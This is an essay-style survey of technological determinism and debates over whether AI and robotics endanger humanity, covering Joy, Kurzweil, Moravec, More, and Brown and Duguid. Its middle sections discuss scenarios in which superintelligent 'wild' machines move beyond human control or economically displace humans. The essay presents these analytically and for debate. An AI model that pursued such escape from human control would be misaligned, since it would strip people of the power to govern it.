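# Technological Determinism and Human Agency in Arguments That Robotics and AI Endanger Humanity

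## What do technological determinism and human agency mean?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely independently of what anyone wants, or that it fixes how society changes, or both. Human agency is the capacity of people, individually or together, to change which technologies exist, when they arrive, what form they take and what effects they have. Both ideas matter to arguments that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) endanger humanity, because anyone who believes in the danger needs some view on whether people could choose not to build the machines.

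Both optimists and pessimists can hold to technological determinism. One writer may expect intelligent machines to bring long life and plenty, and another may expect ruin, yet both may think that nobody controls how the technology develops. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), observed that such optimists and pessimists agree that technological development leaves little room for choice. They differ only in the values they attach to technology, with optimists associating it with prosperity and freedom, and pessimists with domination and the end of mankind. This lack of choice need not trouble an optimist, but it leaves a pessimist with few remedies, and van de Poel notes that the usual one is to give up modern technology altogether. Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, recalls a wave of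 determinism in the humanities after the Second World War, when some writers praised technology for modernising us and others blamed it for the crisis of our culture.

### Four claims under one name

Much of the disagreement over determinism arises because the word covers at least four claims. A writer can accept any one of them and deny the rest.

- Inevitable invention: someone will make the thing, whatever any particular person chooses. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both showed working light bulbs in 1879. Had both men taken up gardening instead, somebody else would very probably have lit our houses.
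- Forced adoption: competition punishes those who decline a useful technology. A café that takes only cash loses customers to the one next door that takes cards, until its owner gives in or closes.
- Built-in effects: the social consequences follow from the technology itself, whoever introduces it and for whatever purpose. Email brought an expectation of quick replies to law firms and parish councils alike, and no one decided that it should.
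- Lock-in: people cannot undo the change afterwards. Once a city has spread out around the car, a family that would rather walk finds the school, the shops and the office miles apart.

A historical example also shows that these claims are distinct. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) discusses interchangeable parts, the system in which any copy of a component fits any copy of the machine. It appeared in France and then independently in England, as a believer in inevitable invention would predict. Yet nothing forced its adoption, and it did not take hold in either country because the governments showed little interest and the market offered little reward. It flourished in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

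The distinction also matters in practice. Someone who believes only that inventions are inevitable can still favour banning their use, while someone who believes only in lock-in has a reason to act early.

### From the hand-mill to the snowmobile

The modern argument usually starts from Karl Marx's 1847 remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords, and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. This is historically doubtful. *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie, 1984) cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill made it easier to collect dues.

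MacKenzie also separated two theses that the remark combines. The first is that technical change causes social change, and the second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. A thoroughgoing determinist needs both, and MacKenzie doubts that Marx held either in a strong form. In his long discussion of the factory in *Capital*, Marx described social relations shaping the machinery. The hand-mill remark also has a milder reading, because "determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel. On that reading, the technology of an age limits what people can do but leaves them room to push against those limits.

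The French thinker Jacques Ellul took the stronger position in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean methods and organisation as much as machines. He saw it as a whole way of acting, devoted to efficiency, that grows largely independently of human choices. People still choose in Ellul's account, but under pressure, and they nearly always choose the efficient method.

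Heilbroner's version is more cautious and easier to test. He argued that technology advances along one main path, so no society reaches the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. As evidence, he cited that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology makes few sudden leaps, and that experts can predict its general direction decades ahead. He attributed these patterns to two constraints on what an age can build, its knowledge and its supporting trades. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful one became possible only when metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy.

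This evidence suggests that some technologies cannot appear before others, but it does not show that they must appear at all. Heilbroner confined the sequence to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he claimed that it was plausible, not proven.

Heilbroner called for a "soft determinism" about the effects of technology. The steam-mill needed workers who came to one place and kept the hours of the machinery, and it needed managers to supervise them, whoever owned the mill. But the Soviet Union ran much the same equipment as the capitalist countries under a different political order. Heilbroner therefore expected the computer to bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to predict whether capitalists or commissars would employ them. He also thought determinism belonged to a particular historical period, when technology looks like an outside force because markets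 and science have unleashed technical change while public control over it is still rudimentary. If he was right, people could bring determinism to an end.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that a determinist in the strongest sense must believe that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all the rest of its life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Winner found very few thinkers willing to defend this view, and he did not think anyone could prove it, because nobody can isolate technology from climate, religion, markets and other causes. He still thought it would be a mistake to drop the subject for these reasons.

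His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s the Skolts took up the snowmobile to make herding faster, and it did, but it also had effects that nobody had chosen. They could do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the reindeer became wild again. The herds became less fertile, possibly because the machines stampeded pregnant females. Many families could not keep up with the cost of the machines, so they sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian community soon had clear winners and losers.

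The story is good evidence that a technology can have large effects that nobody intended, but weaker evidence that those effects are built into the technology. Snowmobiles at a ski resort have no such effects, and the effects in Finland depended on reindeer, cash and who could master the new skills. Pelto thought that neither a purely technical nor a purely cultural explanation was adequate.

### Social shaping and momentum

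From the 1980s, a group of sociologists and historians replied that technology is itself a social product. In this view, called social shaping or social constructivism, interests, institutions and choices determine which technologies people make and what those technologies do. Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch, two of its founders, studied the early bicycle. Young sportsmen admired the high-wheeled model for its speed and daring, while other riders thought it dangerous. The lower bicycle we know today won out only after years of competition among designs.

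This view largely prevailed among specialists. According to the summary of Smith's essay collection, *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find that they are social products open to democratic control. But van de Poel points out that Bijker's model gives no independent place to what is technically feasible at a given time, even though a social group that wants a perpetual-motion machine cannot get one.

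The social shaping view has gained much less acceptance outside universities. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), complains that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as out of control at some level. He recalls a later essay in which Winner told his constructivist colleagues that their methods were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" in dealing with present ones.

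Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, stood between the two schools. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes his view that social pulls and constraints shape power networks, together with the inherent possibilities of the technology. But as a network grows, it gathers "technological momentum". It acquires expensive equipment, trained engineers, regulators and millions of customers, and most of these people have reasons to keep it going. Hughes thought that social shaping best explains young systems, and that determinism becomes more accurate as they age and become harder to change.

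Momentum makes a technology hard to control, a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. The usual response is to try harder to predict the effects. Van de Poel prefers to delay the entrenchment. He would introduce AI gradually, through small, supervised trials, much as doctors test a new drug.

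### Why determinism looks stronger from a distance

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the schools. He noted that scholars had come to use the word "determinism" mainly to dismiss one another. He proposed using it for any claim that puts more weight than usual on technology's autonomy or its power to shape society, and then sorting such claims into kinds. He described the main kinds again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

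Dafoe said the easiest kind of technological determinism to accept is technological politics, in which people pursue their aims through the things they build. The straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Such a case involves plenty of agency, but it belongs to the planner, not the rioter. Dafoe's typology also includes Hughes's momentum and the drift that worried Winner, in which unintended consequences push societies to outcomes that neither a fixed path nor a choice explains. The remaining kind is the long-term trend. Over centuries, buildings have become taller, transport has become faster and civilisations have used more energy, even though many people wanted something else. Dafoe explains these trends by military and economic competition.

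Dafoe's most useful point is that scholars' conclusions often depend on the scale at which they work. Those who study individuals and decisions at close range tend to conclude that individuals and decisions matter, while those who study whole societies over long periods tend towards determinism. Dafoe compares them to rival students of waves. Some have shown that wind makes waves, and others that thrown rocks do. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The experts on wind and rocks would be wrong to dismiss this observation merely because the observer cannot explain how the Moon moves the sea.

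The comparison does show that a pattern can be real before anyone has explained it. But scholars may also disagree partly because they use different materials. Archives largely record people making decisions, which a graph covering five thousand years leaves out. Even if determinism is true over millennia, we could infer little from it about timing. A thirty-year delay would be invisible on such a graph, but it could determine whether people manage to make a dangerous machine safe before it arrives.

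### Fatalism and free will

None of the four claims amounts to fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. A fatalist about illness sees no point in calling the doctor, because the patient will recover or die regardless. A determinist thinks that recovery has causes, which may include the doctor. Likewise, anyone who says that competition forces the café owner to take cards is talking about her wants and fears, and the card reader is there because she decided to install it. If the bank tripled its fees, she and her neighbour might both go back to cash.

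Winner makes the same point about Marx, whose theory does not rule out free and deliberate decisions. Marx doubted that occasions for them come up very often, since most change consists of many small adaptations that add up to something nobody chose.

Technological determinism is also separate from the question of free will. A metaphysical determinist believes that every event, including every human decision, follows from earlier causes. That person can still reject technological determinism entirely, believing that the important causes are kings, treaties and religious scruples. Someone who believes that the will is perfectly free can also think that competition regularly leaves people with only one sensible option. Heilbroner borrowed the phrase "soft determinism" from William James's writing about free will, which probably made the two subjects harder for readers to keep apart.

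### Whose agency?

The meaning of "we can't stop it" depends largely on who "we" are. In August 1945, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and several colleagues, then prisoners of the Allies, learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. One of them, Otto Hahn, had discovered uranium fission and was in despair. In the recollection that Winner retells, Heisenberg argued that the individual scientist is replaceable, and that Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission a few years later if Hahn had not. Heisenberg said the worst of it was that it had all been "so unavoidable".

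He was probably right that Hahn was replaceable. But even if each physicist could be replaced, it does not follow that physicists acting together had no choice, much less that the government had none when it decided to pay for a bomb.

The same gap exists at every larger scale. A firm that would lose too much by holding back alone may be able to do so if a law also binds its rivals. A state in that position would need a treaty. Humanity as a whole has no competitor to fear, but it also has no settled way of making decisions, so the claim that humanity could stop describes what people could do if they managed to agree. People also have unequal shares of whatever agency there is. Winner gives the example of a badly built supertanker that breaks up and pollutes a coast. Its owner and designers made choices, but the people on the beach do not remember being consulted about them.

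Some writers credit technology itself with agency. The sociologist Ullica Segerstrale, in *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, discusses Kevin Kelly, the first editor of *Wired*, whose book argues that technology "wants" to evolve. For looms or railways, this can only be a figure of speech. With AI it may become literal, since engineers can now build systems that act and learn on their own, often in ways that van de Poel calls unpredictable. "Autonomous technology" can therefore mean either a process of invention that no one directs or a machine that acts by itself, and the two are easy to confuse. People might freely decide to build such machines, which might then take away their power to decide. Writers who fear this outcome still believe that humans have agency now.

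### Optimists, pessimists and the question of choice

Segerstrale observes that people can be optimistic or pessimistic whether they believe in autonomous technology or in human choice. This gives four positions, each of which has had at least one well-known proponent.

| | Technology advances whatever people choose | People can choose its course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | Ray Kurzweil, inventor: computing power grows inevitably, and humans will merge with intelligent machines | Jaron Lanier, computer scientist: digital technology can serve everyone if people redesign it and pay those whose data it uses |
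| Pessimist | Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics: scientists cannot suppress the new techniques, and there is only slight hope that the good will outweigh the harm | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems: robotics and related fields could destroy humanity, so people should give up the most dangerous research |

These writers fit the categories only roughly. Lanier is optimistic only if people change how the internet economy works. Wiener, writing in 1947, was thinking of individual scientists, who would merely leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers" if they held back. Van de Poel counts Joy among the determinists because of the future Joy describes, yet Joy's call to give up research makes sense only if people can do so.

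Other writers fit partly in both columns. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose October 2025 video lecture is the main example in Zachary's article, assumes that AI will transform the United States and fears that it will destroy perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years. But he insists that the harm is avoidable, and proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for everyone. Zachary finds determinism in Sanders's description of AI as a force that acts on society from outside. In terms of the four claims, Sanders treats the technology's arrival as settled but denies that its effects are built in.

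## What did Joy, Kurzweil and their critics disagree about in 2000?

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that had championed digital technology for most of a decade, published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, a prominent figure in the industry. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make humans extinct, and that people should therefore give up some of the research. Ray Kurzweil, who replied that autumn, agreed that these technologies were coming but disagreed about whether anyone could stop them and what would be lost by trying.

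Joy said his unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. He left with part of the draft of Kurzweil's next book.

### Joy's argument

Joy started from self-replication. A robot, an engineered microbe or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may soon become millions, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst knocks out a machine or a service. He argued that it could do far more damage in the physical world. He quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within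 days.

A country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, and chemical and biological weapons also tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without big facilities or rare materials, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. He had in mind Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease in revenge.

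Commerce made matters worse, because companies were developing the new technologies to sell, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. Joy blamed the financial incentives and competitive pressures of global capitalism, which brings him close to the claim of forced adoption. Commercial technologies are also harder to police. Inspectors can look for a bomb test, but they would have trouble telling a laboratory that makes medicines from one that makes plagues.

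Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. He thought that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that those who left might take the same problems with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

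Joy's model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy said the Americans saw that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them also arms its enemies. For the new technologies, he wanted inspections, whistleblowers, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. He admitted that inspecting so many companies would threaten privacy and trade secrets.

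If knowledge alone is enough, the conclusion is harder to reach, because the mad biologist could go ahead even if every respectable laboratory held back. Joy's answer was to act before the knowledge exists. Ideas need no mining or refining, he wrote, and "Once they are out, they are out." This claim about lock-in explains his hurry. Relinquishment might work on a discovery nobody has made yet, but it can do little about one already on the internet.

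### A process with a life of its own

Joy sometimes sounds like Jacques Ellul, but he did not believe it was too late to change course. He wrote that the progress of technology can "take on a life of its own" and that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He also borrowed Thoreau's complaint that we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us. But he quoted with admiration the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that humanity had become a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions. Joy said that if he came to think his own work made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop.

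These statements are compatible if "a life of its own" describes what happens when nobody intervenes, even though someone still could. On this reading, scientists are absorbed in discovery, each advance is sensible on its own, and the dangers add up without anyone choosing them. Joy saw the atomic bomb project as an example, since it continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose.

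The more serious difficulty is that Joy's remedy is too small for the problem he described. He blamed markets, rivalry and the habits of the whole human species, but he appealed to the consciences of individual scientists, whose employers will replace any who resign on principle.

Joy seems to have felt this difficulty himself. In an interview three years later, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he stood by everything he had written and said that markets kept pouring money into dangerous fields because "they don't have to pay the bill". Even so, he wanted scientists to police themselves, with encouragement from international organisations, rather than have governments take charge. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept this, Joy replied, "Catastrophe." He had also written two drafts of a follow-up book. The second set out remedies, but he was holding it back because they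 did not satisfy him.

He still thought people could influence the outcome. He told Reiss that they might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties, and he called that "a choice, whether we realize it or not".

### Moravec's marsupials

The most alarming passage about robots in Joy's essay is quoted from *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, who helped found Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme. Moravec begins ten million years ago, when the sea separated North and South America and the south was populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. He writes that after the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

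Moravec argues that superior robots would do the same to us in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, bidding up their prices. Humans, whose work would by then be worth little, could no longer afford the necessities of life. This could happen even if no robot were hostile to humans.

Moravec then makes a large exception. No market is completely free, because governments collect taxes and force people to do things that the market would not. He thought that judicious coercion of this kind could support humans "in high style" on what robots produce, perhaps for a long while. His displacement argument therefore applies only to an economy that nobody governs. The comparison with marsupials and placentals does not really help him beyond that point, because the animals had nothing like a government. Not every marsupial lost, either,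 since the opossum spread north and now lives as far away as Canada.

Given this exception, whether humans can afford to live depends on whether they can keep governing industries cleverer than they are. Joy reports Moravec's view that our main job in this century would be passing laws to keep the robot industries "nice".

*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* calls intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability" unless some cataclysm intervenes, because every step towards them benefits the people who create, manufacture and use them. Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence in less than fifty years. He thought people might induce "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a time, but that the future would belong to "wild" ones beyond human control.

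None of this upset Moravec much. He thought of the machines as humanity's children, and of extinction as a comfortable retirement followed by a graceful exit. He and Joy shared most of a forecast but differed in their values. Joy also asked his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about the prospect of humans merging with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

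### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the dangers far-fetched. Under his theory, the "law of accelerating returns", technology advances at least exponentially, so he expected future technologies to arrive sooner than most people did. He thought that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. According to Joy, Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

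Kurzweil rejected abandoning whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He doubted that anyone would want to tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because a terrorist might one day misuse the science. He also thought it could not be done, because nanotechnology had no headquarters that a government could close. Many projects were pursuing it for different reasons, and he saw it as the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of technology. He argued that anyone who dropped out would lose money, and called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

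That phrase is persuasive if someone stops alone, but much less so if everyone stops together. Everyone would still lose the benefits, but that loss is very different from suicide and should be weighed against the danger.

Kurzweil's other main objection was that a ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation, leaving the least responsible people, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on deadly skills. How true this is depends on the technology. A ban on whisky, which people can distil in a shed, is easier to evade than a ban on microprocessors, which they cannot make there. If companies enter a field for money, as Kurzweil said, a ban would send most of the money and engineers elsewhere and slow the work that continued in secret. His objection is strongest for engineered viruses, which may need only a small laboratory and a capable biologist. Joy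 would find this hard to dispute, because he himself argued that knowledge alone would be enough.

Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment but wanted it to be "fine-grained". He endorsed a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could replicate in the natural environment. He also liked the "Broadcast Architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine must fetch the instructions for each copy of itself from a secure central server, so switching off the server stops the copying. Kurzweil would have added regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, though he conceded that the surveillance would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

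Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that such defences can work. They too replicate, and some people once feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. But defences improved, and he put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He thought that society would respond far more intensely to a replicator that killed people. He may be right, but programmers learned to stop computer viruses by dealing with thousands of them, and people might not get the chance to learn this way from a sufficiently deadly replicator.

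Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of what to give up, and five years later they agreed completely about one case. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and the American health department had put its full genome on a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" because it was in effect the design of a weapon. They suggested that researchers could publish particular findings, such as which mutation might help explain the virus's virulence, and share the full sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

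The proposal combined Joy's fear of knowledge with Kurzweil's preference for small prohibitions. Both men knew it was too late and compared it to gathering the horses back into the barn.

### Is technology a single system?

Kurzweil's reply quotes "one observer", who says that modern technology is a unified system, so people can't get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. Kurzweil then reveals that the observer is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who murdered three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. Kurzweil's book had surprised Joy in the same way, by quoting Kaczynski on how people might drift into dependence on machines. Joy had good reason to recoil, because one of the bombs had gravely injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. He still thought he had to answer Kaczynski's reasoning.

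Kaczynski used medicine as his example. Medical progress depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need costly equipment that only a rich and technically advanced society can supply. He concluded that anyone who wants modern medicine must accept the whole technological system.

Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski about this entanglement but said he was wrong about the balance of good and harm. If the parts of technology can't be separated, people have to judge it as a whole. Kaczynski thought it was bad on balance and would have renounced all of it, while Kurzweil thought it was good on balance and wanted to keep nearly everything.

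But if the claim is taken strictly, and no bad part of a technology can be removed, then Kurzweil's proposals fail along with Joy's. Kurzweil wanted to remove replicators that carry their own instructions, so he must have believed that some bad parts can be removed. The medical example is consistent with this, because hospitals need chemistry but not nerve gas. The influenza proposal also assumed that scientists could separate a useful finding from a dangerous recipe.

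People therefore have to judge case by case how closely a danger is tied to things they want. Advanced AI looks like one of the harder cases, because the abilities that make it useful to a chemist could also make it useful to a poisoner.

### More's objections

The philosopher Max More criticized relinquishment more harshly than Kurzweil did, calling it unworkable and "ethically appalling" in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More was a transhumanist, meaning that he wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

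More wrote that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Many of them badly needed the technology's medical and material benefits, and governments wanted the military ones. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the power-hungry. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technology faster, so that they would have the best defences.

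The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than More made it sound. Over half a century after Hiroshima, fewer than ten of the world's nearly two hundred countries had the bomb. More could reply that even one country with a self-replicating weapon would be too many. Accelerating, as he advised, may help a country defend itself against somebody else's weapon, but it does not help against a machine that escapes its own makers, however careful they are. More himself wanted people to think harder about how to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI".

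More objected to relinquishment on ethical grounds. He accepted that human extinction would be a terrible loss, and that relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced the risk and did little harm. But he thought it had practically no chance of success and would harm billions of people who were ill, hungry or growing old. He wrote that ageing and death were already a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time.

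More also said he would not necessarily favour relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate and valued the unhindered search for knowledge. This objection does not depend on determinism, so a treaty with perfect inspections would answer his first objection but not this one. Some people who say that a technology cannot be stopped would not want to stop it if they could, so it is worth asking which objection they mean.

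### Brown and Duguid against both sides

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Joy and the enthusiasts were making the same mistake. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused both camps of "tunnel vision", of seeing the technology clearly but hardly seeing anything around it. In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they called this mistake technological determinism. Determinists look at a technology, work out what it will do to society, and then decide whether they like the result.

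Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would drive the family car. As late as 1974, experts expected 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century. The country ended up with about a hundred. Brown and Duguid attributed the shortfall to environmentalists, protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, along with unforeseen technical problems and the interests of coal and gas producers.

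Langer's car is poor evidence for the power of society because the engineering was hopeless. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientists at Los Alamos, said in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes. Nuclear power stations are a better example, because engineers knew how to build them and the United States still built far fewer than the experts had predicted. But Americans could use coal and gas instead. A society can more easily refuse a technology when it has a good substitute, and it is unclear what a society could substitute for machines that think better than its rivals' machines.

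The other, more recent example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought their triumph was certain. Within about a year, European governments had put up legal barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and the American firm Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, but was spending hundreds of millions to deal with grain that StarLink had contaminated. One supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was "dead".

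He spoke too soon, since by Joy's figures more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other forms of life. American farmers went on planting engineered crops, while most European countries largely kept them out of their fields. This is good evidence that politics can decide where people adopt a technology, but weaker evidence that politics can keep a technology out of the world, as Joy needed it to.

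Brown and Duguid also doubted that replicating machines would sweep across the planet. Replication depends on surroundings, and early replicators would be fragile and need precise conditions that people could control. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake about human population growth when he calculated that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew about sixfold, because families and farming changed in ways he hadn't accounted for.

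Brown and Duguid's best criticism concerned Joy's remedy. They thought he relied only on individual conscience to restrain technology because Silicon Valley distrusted institutions. At the start of the twentieth century, Americans had responded to cars, telephones and crowded cities with antitrust laws and many new associations, and the nuclear age had brought agencies to deal with proliferation and waste. Brown and Duguid wanted people to create new institutions again. They did not say what these should be, but their proposal does address the mismatch of scale in Joy's essay.

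### The record since 2000

Brown and Duguid were wrong about machines' ability to learn. They wrote in 2000 that robots were handicapped by an "inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language or common sense. Today developers usually build AI systems by training them, and machines converse fluently on almost any subject. Brown and Duguid argued that people learn to talk and think through social life, which robots lack. They did not foresee that developers could train a machine on the enormous amount of writing people produce in their social lives.

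The critics had warned others against extrapolation, but they also extrapolated when they assumed that slow progress in the past meant slow progress in the future. They cited a poll of experts at a robotics conference in 2000, who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. The experts' close knowledge of the machines of 2000 probably skewed their judgment of what later robots could do.

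This failure does not refute their claim about social forces, since laws, customers and protesters may still affect what people do with a machine that can hold a conversation. But Brown and Duguid expected society to organise itself while the machines remained feeble, and machines improved at language and learning too quickly for that. Brown and Duguid's forecast for nanotechnology was better. Joy thought a breakthrough to machines that assemble things molecule by molecule was quite likely within twenty years, while they thought useful systems were probably decades away. Nobody has yet built the self-replicating assemblers he feared.

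Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would take about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that could make improved copies of itself. By 2003 he was less sure about hardware progress, and told Reiss that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, might stop holding around 2014.

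The number of robots is growing, but people are building them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. In *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, published by the Chinese business outlet Caijing, 古月 (2026) reports that only 13 per cent of the roughly 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses. Most of the rest were used for entertainment, education, data collection and showing visitors around.

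Reliability is a large part of the problem. A robot that gets each movement right 99 per cent of the time will complete ten in a row only about 90 per cent of the time. The electronics company Xiaomi needed three months to raise its robots' success rate at one nut-fitting station from 90.2 to 98 per cent, which still leaves one failure in fifty attempts. 古月 also reports that advanced robot hands last between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial use.

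Unfamiliar tasks are harder still. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that the most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In one sign of improvement, a model from the company Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without any training in that task.

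Joy's timing may still prove about right. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a conference in November 2026 that robots' poor understanding of physical contact was the main remaining obstacle, and that he expected a solution within one to three years. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but if he is right, a generally capable robot could arrive at about the date Joy gave. The "small step" from there to a robot species looks much larger, because a robot whose hands wear out in three months depends on people for new ones and is far from being able to build its own replacement.

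## Would advanced AI be invented whatever anyone chose?

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about whether people could stop intelligent machines, but both expected the machines to arrive if nobody tried to stop them. Some writers go further and hold that advanced AI would be invented whatever anyone chose. This claim of inevitable invention leaves open whether people would have to use the machines or could get rid of them later.

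### Growth curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technical progress accelerates because engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so each generation takes less time than the one before. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people also invest more in it, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

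In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil described progress as a cascade of S-curves. A method improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as it nears its limits, by which time engineers have moved to another method with its own curve. He counted the shrinking of transistors on chips (Moore's law) as the fifth method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to run out by 2019 and another method to take over.

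Physical limits explain why each curve flattens, but they don't guarantee that a new technology will follow. Kurzweil's evidence is that one has followed every time so far. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole series may be the steep middle of one large S-curve. It is hard to tell from the data who is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

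*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), gives reasons to distrust both men's curves. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

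Even a correct curve would only record what people did while hardly anyone was trying to stop them. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising a talk by Kurzweil, was impressed that the dot-com crash did not show up in his graph of online sales. This suggests that the trend can survive a financial panic, but not that it would survive a government closing chip factories. Kurzweil's own explanation also depends on people choosing to invest in whatever is paying off, so the curve would presumably bend if enough of them chose otherwise.

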